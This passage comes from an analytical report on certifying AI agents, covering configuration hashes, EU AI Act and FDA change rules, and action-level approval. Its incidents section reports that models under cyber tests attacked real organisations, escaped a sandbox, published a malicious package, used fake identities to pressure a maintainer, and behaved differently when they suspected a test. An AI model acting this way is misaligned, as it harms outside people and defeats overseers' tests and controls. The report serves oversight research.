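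It would help less with the other components. The processor in the company's server can't measure a model that runs on the provider's computers, so an unannounced change there stays hidden unless the provider supplies its own attestation. A company that runs an open-weight model itself could get that evidence. For change 5, the record would show the agent's call to release a payment, but only after the agent had made it.

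TRACE is also new, and its package page describes a first draft, version 0.1, for publication in June 2026. Poireault reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE's reference library in ten weeks, but one developer's automated builds can download a library thousands of times, so this doesn't show how many companies use it. The Linux Foundation provides neutral governance, and an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI hosts the technical work. The companies that developed TRACE still have a commercial interest in it, since several sell the hardware or cloud services it runs on.

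### An unchanged agent can still be unsafe

Suppose the invoice agent has never checked for duplicate payments, and nobody noticed when the head of finance signed its certificate. The hash will match every day, the processor will attest to the approved harness, and the agent will keep drafting some payments twice. These checks also can't detect new attacks. If someone discovers in March how to get past an agent that passed its tests in February, the agent is less safe even though its configuration hasn't changed. The approved entries may also be harmful when combined.

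If the manifest covers the sandbox, repairing the sandbox breaks the match. This gives the company a reason to delay the repair, as a strict audit rule does.

Zhou's scheme doesn't require the person who signs a certificate to test the agent first. The head of finance can sign a certificate for an agent that nobody has examined, and every later check will succeed. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools and weekly updates needs about 520 certificate operations a year, and calls the overhead negligible because each takes less than 100 microseconds. But that is only the time needed to compute the signature. If a person also spent half an hour on review for each operation, the reviews would take 260 hours a year, so signers could face considerable pressure to skip them.

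Zhou suggests reducing the number of new signatures with entries that accept a range of versions, such as any version 2 of a search tool, and with short-lived certificates that renew automatically. Both would save work by letting some changes through without review. That may be acceptable for a search tool, but the invoice company should pin the exact version of anything involved in payments.

A certifier who tests the agent, such as an AIUC-1 auditor, could include in the report the hash of the configuration that the testers attacked. A supplier could then ask the company for signed evidence of the current hash. If the two match, the test results apply to the configuration now in service, at least for the components the hash covers. If they differ, the supplier can't tell from the hashes what changed or whether it matters. The auditor should therefore also keep the full manifest, so that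 someone can compare it with the current one and decide which tests to repeat.

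## Legal rules on change: the EU AI Act and US medical devices

A hash can show that an agent has changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change needs a new review. EU and US law both have rules for this kind of decision. The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get approval for some changes in advance.

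Neither rule applies to the invoice agent, which isn't a medical device and almost certainly isn't high-risk. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under EU safety law. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* lists the eight areas where a system's purpose can also make it high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Matching suppliers' invoices to orders isn't in any of them.

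The clerk's involvement does not affect whether the agent is high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), as summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, that depends on the system's intended purpose, regardless of human involvement. The agent would remain outside the high-risk category if it released payments without the clerk. But it would become high-risk if the company used it to rate how well each clerk works, even if a manager checked every rating, because evaluating employees is a listed use.

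### Where an agent fits in the Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and other companies build it into their products. An AI system adds at least an interface to the model so that people can use it. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is an AI system. The Act has no separate category for agents, so the model's maker has duties for the model and the agent's supplier has duties for the system. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

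Agents that aren't high-risk can still be subject to the Act's transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026 to agents intended to interact with people or generate content. These rules could affect the invoice agent if its new dispute skill (change 3) involves writing to suppliers.

Suppliers can't easily avoid the high-risk category by dividing an agent into parts or marketing it vaguely. According to Mondaq's summary, the draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, if a supplier presents an agent as suitable for almost anything, its intended purpose includes the high-risk uses, and excluding them in the terms of service may not change that.

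The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and to 2 August 2028 for products and safety components.

The Omnibus also clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market. If a supplier has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly after that date. A supplier of high-risk agents therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and to describe later updates as insignificant.

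### What counts as a substantial modification

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. This process, called conformity assessment, often produces no certificate in the sense used here, because the provider usually carries it out itself. Among systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, only biometric ones currently involve an outside body.

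Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system has gone on the market or into service, which the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*). The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Under Article 43(4), the modified system then needs a new conformity assessment. The provider may not have to redo every test, since the EU's general guidance on product rules doesn't require it to repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect.

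The Act is inconsistent about how certain a change's effect on compliance must be to require a new assessment. The definition covers changes that do affect compliance, while Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, covers any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Nobody can rule out beforehand that a new model version will alter the agent's accuracy, so nearly every new version would need a new assessment under the recital's wording. Under the definition's wording, the provider could test the new version first and continue under the old assessment if the tests showed that compliance was unaffected.

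Under an explicit exemption in Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after its release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider fixed them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. A recruitment tool that adjusts its rankings after feedback from recruiters could qualify if it stays within the documented limits. Replacing one model version with another isn't learning of this kind, but a planned replacement may still be exempt because the definition of a substantial modification excludes any change the provider planned for.

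Schnurr points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. No outsider approves that choice beforehand if the system is self-assessed. A provider could write "we will update the model from time to time" and later claim that it had planned every update. An authority might reject such a vague plan, but probably only after the updated agent had been in use for a while.

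### The same six changes in a recruitment agent

Suppose a high-risk agent has the same kinds of components as the invoice agent. It reads emailed job applications, checks each against the job's requirements and an outside register of qualifications, and drafts an invitation or a rejection. A recruiter sends the reply. Applications for jobs that pay more than €50,000 go to a manager first.

| Change | Substantial modification? | What decides it |
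|---|---|---|
| 1. New model version | Depends | Whether the first assessment planned for it, and whether accuracy or bias changes |
| 2. Open network access | Probably | It gives attackers new routes, which affects cybersecurity |
| 3. Skill for answering complaints from rejected applicants | Unclear | Whether this goes beyond the purpose in the first assessment |
| 4. Rewritten description of the qualifications tool | Unclear | Whether an outside firm's text is part of the system, and whether it alters the results |
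| 5. Permission to send replies | Almost certainly | Rejections can go out without a recruiter seeing them, which affects human oversight |
| 6. Manager's limit raised to €80,000 | Probably, unless planned | Fewer applications reach a manager |

The Cloud Security Alliance's draft lists four kinds of change that require a new audit, whereas the AI Act's rule depends on what a change does, so it can cover any of the seven components. The AI Act's rule is also harder to apply, because competent lawyers could disagree on half of this table.

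Whether change 3 is a substantial modification depends on details of the new skill. Schnurr considers a retailer whose system ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The modification is probably substantial if the retailer starts using the system to choose existing staff for promotion, gives it their performance reviews as new data and adds a feature that analyses videos. The answer is less clear if the retailer only extends the system to all its advertised jobs. A skill for complaints lies between these cases, since the agent still deals with outside applicants but now does a different job.

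Draft guidance on another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, offers a useful method for assessing change 2. The method is to check whether a software update introduces new threats, makes new attacks possible, or alters the likelihood or effect of known risks. Open network access would let a malicious application make the agent send other applicants' data to a stranger, so change 2 meets at least the second criterion.

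The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026. Schnurr suggests that the guidelines should group changes by where they happen: in the model, in the system around it (including tools, prompts and agent software), in the safeguards, or in human oversight. These groups would cover most of a manifest, though the guidelines would need to mention credentials and permissions explicitly.

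Schnurr also recommends normally keeping routine updates outside the rule, so that providers don't avoid improving their systems for fear of another assessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the supporters of the series in which the paper appeared, and they would benefit from a lenient rule. But the paper also proposes guarding against abuse by checking periodically whether small updates add up to a substantial modification. An agent with dozens of updates a year would need this check more than most products.

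### When a customer becomes the provider

The provider has most of the duties under the Act, and the role can pass to someone else. Under Article 25(1), a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. It then has to carry out the conformity assessment, write the technical documentation and register the system in an EU database.

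According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), customers generally can't make a substantial modification to an off-the-shelf tool with a specific function. Customers can make one to an agent, because they usually issue its credential and set its permissions. If a retailer buys the recruitment agent and its administrator makes change 5, the retailer may become the provider without realising it.

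The original supplier would then stop being the provider of that system, but it would have to help the retailer. Under the Omnibus, this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A supplier whose product isn't high-risk can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers may not turn it into a high-risk system.

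It can be hard to tell when an all-purpose assistant has acquired a high-risk purpose. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company gives the assistant to all its staff, and the personnel department starts using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. The staff still rank the candidates themselves, so it isn't clear whether the company has become a provider. An agent may also start such work itself. If someone asks it to clear the department's inbox, it might rank the applicants as one step of that task. Article 25 deals with a person or company that changes a system's purpose, but in this case nobody would have decided to change it.

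Change 4 also fits the rule badly. On a literal reading, the firm that rewrites its tool's description could count as modifying the recruitment agent, even though it may not know that the agent exists. Schnurr finds no apparent duty on a third party to tell the original provider about a modification, so the provider may not know about the rewrite.

A contract could require the firm to give notice before a tool's description changes. Article 25(4), as amended by the Omnibus, requires the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of a model, tool or service in it to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The provider could include the notice requirement in this agreement. The duty to agree terms doesn't extend to tools that a third party offers to the public under a free and open-source licence, but the provider may be able to run its own copy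 of such a tool and keep it at a fixed version.

### The compute test for modified models

The Commission has a different test for companies that modify a general-purpose model itself. Under its guidelines of July 2025, which Schnurr cites, a company can become the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough measure, the Commission treats a change as significant if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that is more than 10^25 operations.

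None of the six changes to the invoice agent comes close, because the company does no training. A new tool or a wider credential uses no training computation, however much it changes what the agent can do.

Computation is also an imperfect measure of how much retraining changes a model. Removing a model's refusals, as developers had done for the model in Red Hat's attack tests, greatly changes its behaviour but takes far less computation than training it. The computation test makes more sense as a way to decide who should document a model, since a customer who adapts it slightly knows little about how its maker trained it. The audits in Illinois's SB 315 likewise examine developers, not deployed configurations.

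### Predetermined change control plans

Makers of medical software have a similar problem with updates. Retraining a device on data from more patients may improve it, but the FDA authorised the version before the retraining. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer asks the FDA to authorise certain later changes together with the device. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new marketing application. A change outside the plan can still require one.

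The latest version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. The plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, describes in an article on the previous version:

- The description of modifications states what the manufacturer intends to change.
- The modification protocol sets out how it will develop, test and introduce each change, including the results a new version must achieve.
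- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software guides non-specialists in taking ultrasound images of the heart, and its manufacturer included a change control plan for future versions. In one of the studies behind the authorisation, eight nurses without ultrasound expertise used the software, and five cardiologists judged the quality of their images. A manufacturer can repeat such a study, or a smaller test based on it, whenever it changes the software.

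The main difference from the AI Act is who approves the plan. The FDA reviews a device manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, but under the AI Act the provider of a self-assessed recruitment agent can write and approve its own plan. The EU exemption could therefore be much weaker in practice, even though both rules are meant to let suppliers make foreseeable improvements.

### A sample plan for a new model version

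A certifier could approve a similar plan for the invoice agent, although no law requires one. The plan below covers change 1, and all its figures are invented.

It describes a change from version 4.1 of the model to a later release of version 4 from the same provider. Everything else in the manifest stays the same. A version 5 or another provider's model would need a new review.

The protocol has four tests on a copy of the agent, which the company runs before the new version handles any real invoices:

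| Test | Result required |
|---|---|
| 1,000 past invoices with known correct results | At most 15 errors, compared with 10 for version 4.1 when the certifier tested it |
| 300 invoices that match no order | No payment drafted |
| 600 attacks through emails and the outside tool server | No attacker's account number in a draft, and no ledger data sent out |
| Records of all these runs | No attempt to release a payment, and no skipped check for duplicates |

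The limit of 15 errors allows for chance. If the new version is exactly as accurate as 4.1, it will fail this test about 5% of the time. If it makes twice as many errors, it will still pass about 15% of the time.

The attack test is stricter. A version on which one attack in 1,000 succeeds would fail about 45% of the time. This strictness does the company little harm, because it can keep using version 4.1 if the new version fails. Even if no attack succeeds, the test shows only that the attack success rate is below about 0.5%, so the clerk still has to check the drafts.

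If the new version fails any test, the company stays with version 4.1. If it passes, it goes into service, and the company counts the clerk's corrections for four weeks. The clerk normally corrects about 10 of the 500 drafts in a week. If the number exceeds 20 in any week, or the agent tries even once to release a payment, the company returns to version 4.1 the same day and tells the certifier. If the provider has withdrawn version 4.1 by then, the clerks process the invoices by hand until the certifier approves a replacement. The weekly limit would detect a doubled correction rate within the four weeks about 90% of the time.

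The impact assessment gives the reasons for these tests. A new version might read badly scanned invoices better but be more likely to follow instructions in an email, which the attacks should reveal. It might also resolve a conflict between two rules differently. The past invoices will reveal that only if some of them involve such a conflict, so the company has to include some that do.

Every new version should be compared with the version that the certifier tested. If each version were allowed five more errors per 1,000 than the previous one, four updates in a year could raise the rate from 10 to 30 per 1,000, and all four would pass. Schnurr's periodic check is meant to catch this kind of gradual decline.

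A plan could cover some of the other changes too. For change 6, the certifier might approve any limit up to £25,000 as long as the clerk's correction rate stays low. For change 2, it might approve a short list of additional addresses but not the whole internet. Change 5 shouldn't be in any plan, because releasing payments is a different job from the one the certifier examined.

### How far the comparison with medical devices holds

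Caption Guidance helps with one kind of task, and experts can judge the result. The invoice agent is similar, since it has one task and an accountant can say whether a draft is right. The comparison fails for a general assistant that reads mail, writes code and books travel. No set of 1,000 cases represents such varied work, and a manufacturer's impact assessment would have no clear use to refer to.

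The comparison with medical devices is weaker for attacks, even for the invoice agent, because a fraudster adapts to get past the software and a patient's heart doesn't. The company would therefore have to keep adding new attacks to the test, and the plan should state who chooses them.

The greatest difference is who makes the changes. A device manufacturer writes a plan for its own changes, so it can test them first. The invoice company doesn't make its model or its company-register tool. It can hold back a new model version only while the provider still offers the old one. It can't predict how another firm will word the tool description in change 4, so it can plan only its own response. Its harness could keep giving the model the approved description until the agent has passed the tests with the new one. That would turn an unannounced change of wording into a planned one, but it wouldn't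 catch a change in how the tool works.

Medical devices have the same weakness when they depend on each other. Schnurr describes a hospital with linked AI systems from different suppliers. The first system estimates each patient's risk before an operation. The second uses this estimate to advise on anaesthetics, and the third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. Patients with a low estimate get looser alarm limits, so that nurses aren't overwhelmed by false alarms.

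The supplier of the first system then recalibrates it on newer data, as its change control plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. A given score now corresponds to a different group of patients. Nobody has modified the alarm system, which still uses the limits that its own supplier tested with the old scores, so it may now warn too late about some patients.

To catch this, somebody has to test the linked systems together after each update, even if a regulator or certifier has already approved it. For the invoice agent, the company is the obvious choice to run these tests, because it chose the components and can see the drafts they produce. But it will know when to test only if the suppliers announce their updates or its own software detects them.

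## What the test incidents of 2026 showed about certified conditions

A company can also be wrong about its agent even when nobody has updated anything. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that models under test had acted against real people or organisations. Like certification tests, these tests relied on stated conditions, several of which were false.

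Anthropic disclosed three cases on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that provided the test environments.

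Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems. These runs affected three organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 concluded that the internet wasn't real and published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

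Anthropic judged these cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because it was arguably reasonable for the models to believe the prompt. On that reading, fixing the network settings would be enough, without another review of the models.

### Anthropic's revised account

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that reading. It now also blamed two faults in the models, biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is already doing, and recklessness, in which a model pursues its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that it had made strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said they believed.

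The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own, and the copies took 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such signs after only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers then replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and inserted evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real more often, with the share of replays rising from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. The planned upload stopped only when the model was told outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the upload in 22% of replays.

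The false condition still mattered, because Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But a certifier who accepted the July account would have closed the connection and renewed the certificate for a model with an undiagnosed fault.

Anthropic saw no warning of misalignment this severe in its audits before release. Its testers had never tried a security exercise that had signs of both simulation and reality and no permitted solution, but they have since added one.

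The first search also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The January incident had gone undetected for about seven months, and members of Congress had already complained, in a letter from Rep. Casar's office, that the earliest incident then known went undetected for roughly three. Quarterly retests like AIUC-1's wouldn't necessarily have helped, because a retest in the same faulty environment relies on the same false condition.

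### Shared infrastructure as part of the runtime

Anthropic had begun its review because OpenAI disclosed an incident on 21 July. In this case the testers had isolated the test environment, but OpenAI's models broke out through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

This discovery would not have changed a manifest entry that reads "sandbox", so the entry should name the software that enforces the isolation, including any that the operator shares with other agents or customers. If someone finds a vulnerability in that software, a certifier can then look up every certificate that depends on it.

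The record should also name the supplier of the test environment, for the same reason. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* describes a separate case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a weakness in a real website during a test supplied by Irregular. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. All four of Anthropic's incidents also happened in exercises from Irregular, so two competing developers had relied on the same supplier for a condition that neither had checked well enough.

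### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in July 2026, in which seven models attempted a similar security challenge. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, so that agents could download tools for their task. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those ten runs to Mythos 5.

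| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases people's vigilance, not a technical barrier, prevented it.

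Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined, which gives an upper bound of about 7% on their combined rate and a much higher one for any single model. These calculations treat the runs as independent, which they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Resetting only the sandbox between runs would leave such material in place, so the frozen starting state has to include anything earlier runs left on outside services.

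### How the tested configuration differed from the product

To measure the most the models could do, AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking activity in the versions customers use. The task told the agent to break into a network, which few customers ask for. AISI points out that the models weren't commercially available in this configuration, and it saw no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

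The missing filters make a large difference. Anthropic tested its safeguards on its three main incidents and found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, its general-release model, would have blocked all three. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive in Mythos, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

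The 21% therefore shows what Mythos 5 might do if the other safeguards failed, not how often an invoice agent would misbehave, even one running on that model. Red Hat's attack tests had a similar purpose, but they sent malicious requests to a model without refusals. AISI gave models with their normal safety training a legitimate goal, with no attacker involved, and some chose a harmful way to reach it. A test that consists only of prompt injections would miss this kind of failure.

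AISI also found false conditions in its own set-up. In some runs, a faulty task prompt led the agent to believe there was no solution within the permitted scope. This may have pushed agents towards forbidden routes, but some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI had also accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as they improved. If a certifier had approved the same access for the invoice agent, a new model version (change 1) would be a reason to reconsider the approval, even if the network settings hadn't changed.

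### The two analyses of 23 October

AISI and Anthropic worked closely on the incident and published separate analyses on the same day. Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a 2026 study for AISI by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, tested what it would take to stop the attack. An agent on a long task periodically receives a summary of its earlier work, because the full record no longer fits in its context. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, then let the model continue with simulated tools. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 attacked in every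 run they observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

They also questioned the model directly. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the wording of the question. It was clear in only three models when the question was just whether the maintainer was real.

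A certifier who interviews an agent learns only whether the model can state a rule, not whether the agent will follow it. The invoice agent, for example, may answer correctly that it must not draft a payment for an invoice without an order, then draft one an hour later in the middle of a long task.

Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models did better. Newer models may be better trained, or they may more often detect that they are being tested.

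In September, Anthropic already had some evidence for the training explanation. Biased reasoning had declined across its recent models, and adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced such reasoning on a test that the training hadn't included. Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness of being tested may explain part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5, the only one of their seven models that never attacked. Its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment, and models that reason this way generally don't attack. The researchers based this on reading transcripts by hand. Both explanations could be true, and the replay percentages can't distinguish between them.

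### Awareness of being tested

If a model suspects it is being tested, that can distort the result in either direction. A model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack them when it would leave real ones alone, so the test makes it look worse than it is. A model that thinks an examiner is watching may behave unusually well.

Anthropic ran into the first problem in September. In another simulated test, which could not be solved within the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models took such action only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the 30% figure applies to the real world.

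Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence. I find their reason persuasive because, in the incident itself, Mythos 5 claimed that real people were simulated, on grounds as weak as a configuration file for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project. A model that attacks only when it believes it is in a simulation is safe only to the extent that it can tell simulations from reality.

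The second problem makes clean results less informative. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and an examiner sees no misbehaviour in 50 runs. If the model never suspected a test, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 6%. If it suspected one in 40 of the runs, only the other ten are evidence of how it acts when it thinks the work is real, and the bound rises to about 26%.

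Some test results may be impossible to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for the conclusions to be trusted. A certifier in that position should report the test as inconclusive rather than as a pass.

Anthropic measures this awareness by examining a model's internal activations for signs that the model treats a situation as a test and lets this shape a choice. It found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A buyer who sees the 43% figure therefore doesn't know which way to adjust the other results.

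### Instructions that left out the act that mattered

Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but not which systems they could attack. AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving people or to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. A longer list of prohibitions might not have helped much, because few people writing a hacking exercise would have thought to prohibit using fake identities to pressure a software maintainer.

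A list of what the agent may do has no such gaps. In its replays of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic tried a message saying that only the systems and accounts named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when this message was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came between the message and the next action. Even a complete rule can become less effective within a few steps, so the harness should repeat it before consequential actions, or a permission should enforce it.

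The invoice agent's policy has a gap of this kind. The agent may draft a payment only if the invoice matches an order. Suppose the new dispute skill (change 3) also lets the agent write to suppliers, and a manager tells it to clear every invoice by Friday. For an invoice without an order number, the agent might email the sender a list of open orders and ask which one applies. No rule prohibits this, but a fraudster could pick an order from the list and send an invoice that matches it. A tester can look for such gaps by giving the agent tasks it has no permitted way to finish and recording what it tries.

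### What evaluators need access to

Anthropic based its July view largely on what the models wrote in their reasoning. It changed that view after replaying the runs with altered evidence, questioning the models partway through, and examining their internal activations. An outside reviewer with only the transcripts could easily have stopped at the July conclusion.

For its own study, AISI had the full reasoning of every model it analysed and could run the models with their classifiers off. A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the unredacted transcripts of the incident, while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR independently investigate its four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially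 runs for eight weeks. The members of Congress asked Anthropic to commit to publishing METR's findings in full.

Access to a version other than the one released is less useful. thezvi reports that METR tested an early version of a model to estimate how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, and that this version was stronger at such research than the released one. Testing a stronger version may be a cautious way to measure capability, but it is a poor way to test conduct, because later training can change how a model behaves.

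The company that runs the invoice agent can show a certifier its logs, prompts and permissions, but only the model's provider can grant this kind of access to the model. If the provider refuses, the certificate should state that the certifier judged the model by its actions alone.

### Reopening a certificate when a condition proves false

AIUC-1's internal approvals, the Cloud Security Alliance's four triggers, the AI Act's rule on substantial modification and Zhou's hash all respond to changes. Suppose the invoice agent's sandbox had been able to reach the whole internet since the day of certification, because of a mistake like the one in Irregular's environments. The manifest would list four permitted connections, and its hash would match every day. None of these mechanisms would be triggered, because Change 2 would have happened before monitoring began.

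A certificate is a conditional claim. Let *K* be the configuration, *A* the conditions the certifier assumed, and *R* the requirement. The tests support the claim that the agent meets *R* if *K* and *A* both hold. A rule that requires re-review after a change covers only *K*. If *A* turns out to be false, the agent may still meet *R*, but the tests no longer support that conclusion. This suggests that a certifier should also reopen a certificate when a stated condition proves false, even if no component has changed.

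Each of the 2026 cases would have met it:

| Condition that the testers relied on | What they later found |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: the test environment has no internet access | A misconfiguration had left access open |
| OpenAI: the agents can't leave the test environment | An unknown vulnerability let them out |
| AISI: the prompt describes a task with a permitted solution | In some runs the prompt led the agent to believe there was none |
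| AISI: open internet access is an acceptable risk | Newer models used it against real people |

The trigger works only if the certificate lists its conditions in a form that someone can check. For the invoice agent, the list could look like this:

| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The sandbox reaches only four systems | Try to reach a fifth from inside it |
| A clerk reads every draft before releasing the payment | Look for batches of payments released seconds apart, and add a few wrong drafts as a test |
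| The agent's account had the same permissions in the tests as in service | Compare the permissions in the test copy and the live payment system |
| The agent didn't treat the test invoices as a test | Read its reasoning, if the provider allows it |

The first check should happen before every test and at regular intervals afterwards. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating all routes to the internet would have helped reveal its problem sooner. An incident elsewhere is also a reason to check. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and a certifier could require the same of every certificate holder that shares the affected company's supplier or kind of isolation.

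When a condition fails, the certifier first has to find out how long it has been false. If the sandbox had an outside connection only after the tests, the test results are sound, but they apply to a safer agent than the one in service. Closing the connection may restore the certificate, but the company would still have to search its logs for anything the agent did while it was open. If the sandbox was also open during the tests, the certifier has to check those runs for outside connections and repeat any runs that depended on the isolation.

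A certifier can reopen a certificate without withdrawing it. If the clerk has stopped reading drafts, the tests of how well the agent matches invoices are still valid, but the company should stop relying on the clerk as a safeguard that same day. Sometimes a false condition means the agent did better than the certificate claims, as when a tester discovers that a filter recorded as on was off during attacks that all failed. Correcting the record is then enough.

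The certificate holder has little reason to look for false conditions, since it can lose the certificate if it finds one. A certifier can reduce this problem by running some of the checks itself and treating faults that the holder reports promptly more leniently than those the certifier discovers. The certifier also can't list every condition in advance. AISI advises in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that a test environment should prevent harm however the models behave. The payment system's block on releases by the invoice agent is one such protection.

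## Approving each action instead of certifying the agent

The payment system's block on releases works whatever model, skills or prompt the agent has. So if software outside the model checks every consequential action, such as a payment or a deletion, the company may not need to certify the agent's configuration or know much about what is inside it.

Institutions already govern powerful professionals by checking their actions. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) gives the example of a doctor prescribing a controlled drug. The prescription requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration, each confirmed by a separate source, but nobody monitors the doctor's reasoning.

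This approach avoids several problems with certificates. The check takes place when the agent acts, so it still applies if the agent has changed since a certifier tested it. If a model behaves well only during tests, every real payment it makes is still checked. The check also works if an attacker controls the model completely. And it can catch mistakes that have nothing to do with the configuration, such as paying a second invoice for goods the company paid for yesterday.

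### How an agent gets permission to deploy software

In Salfeld-Nebgen's main example, a coding agent has finished a feature and wants to put it into service. The agent can plan and write code as it likes, but it has no credential for deployment. It acts as a courier for evidence:

1. The agent tells a central service, the hub, what it wants to do. The hub issues a random request number and lists the evidence it needs.
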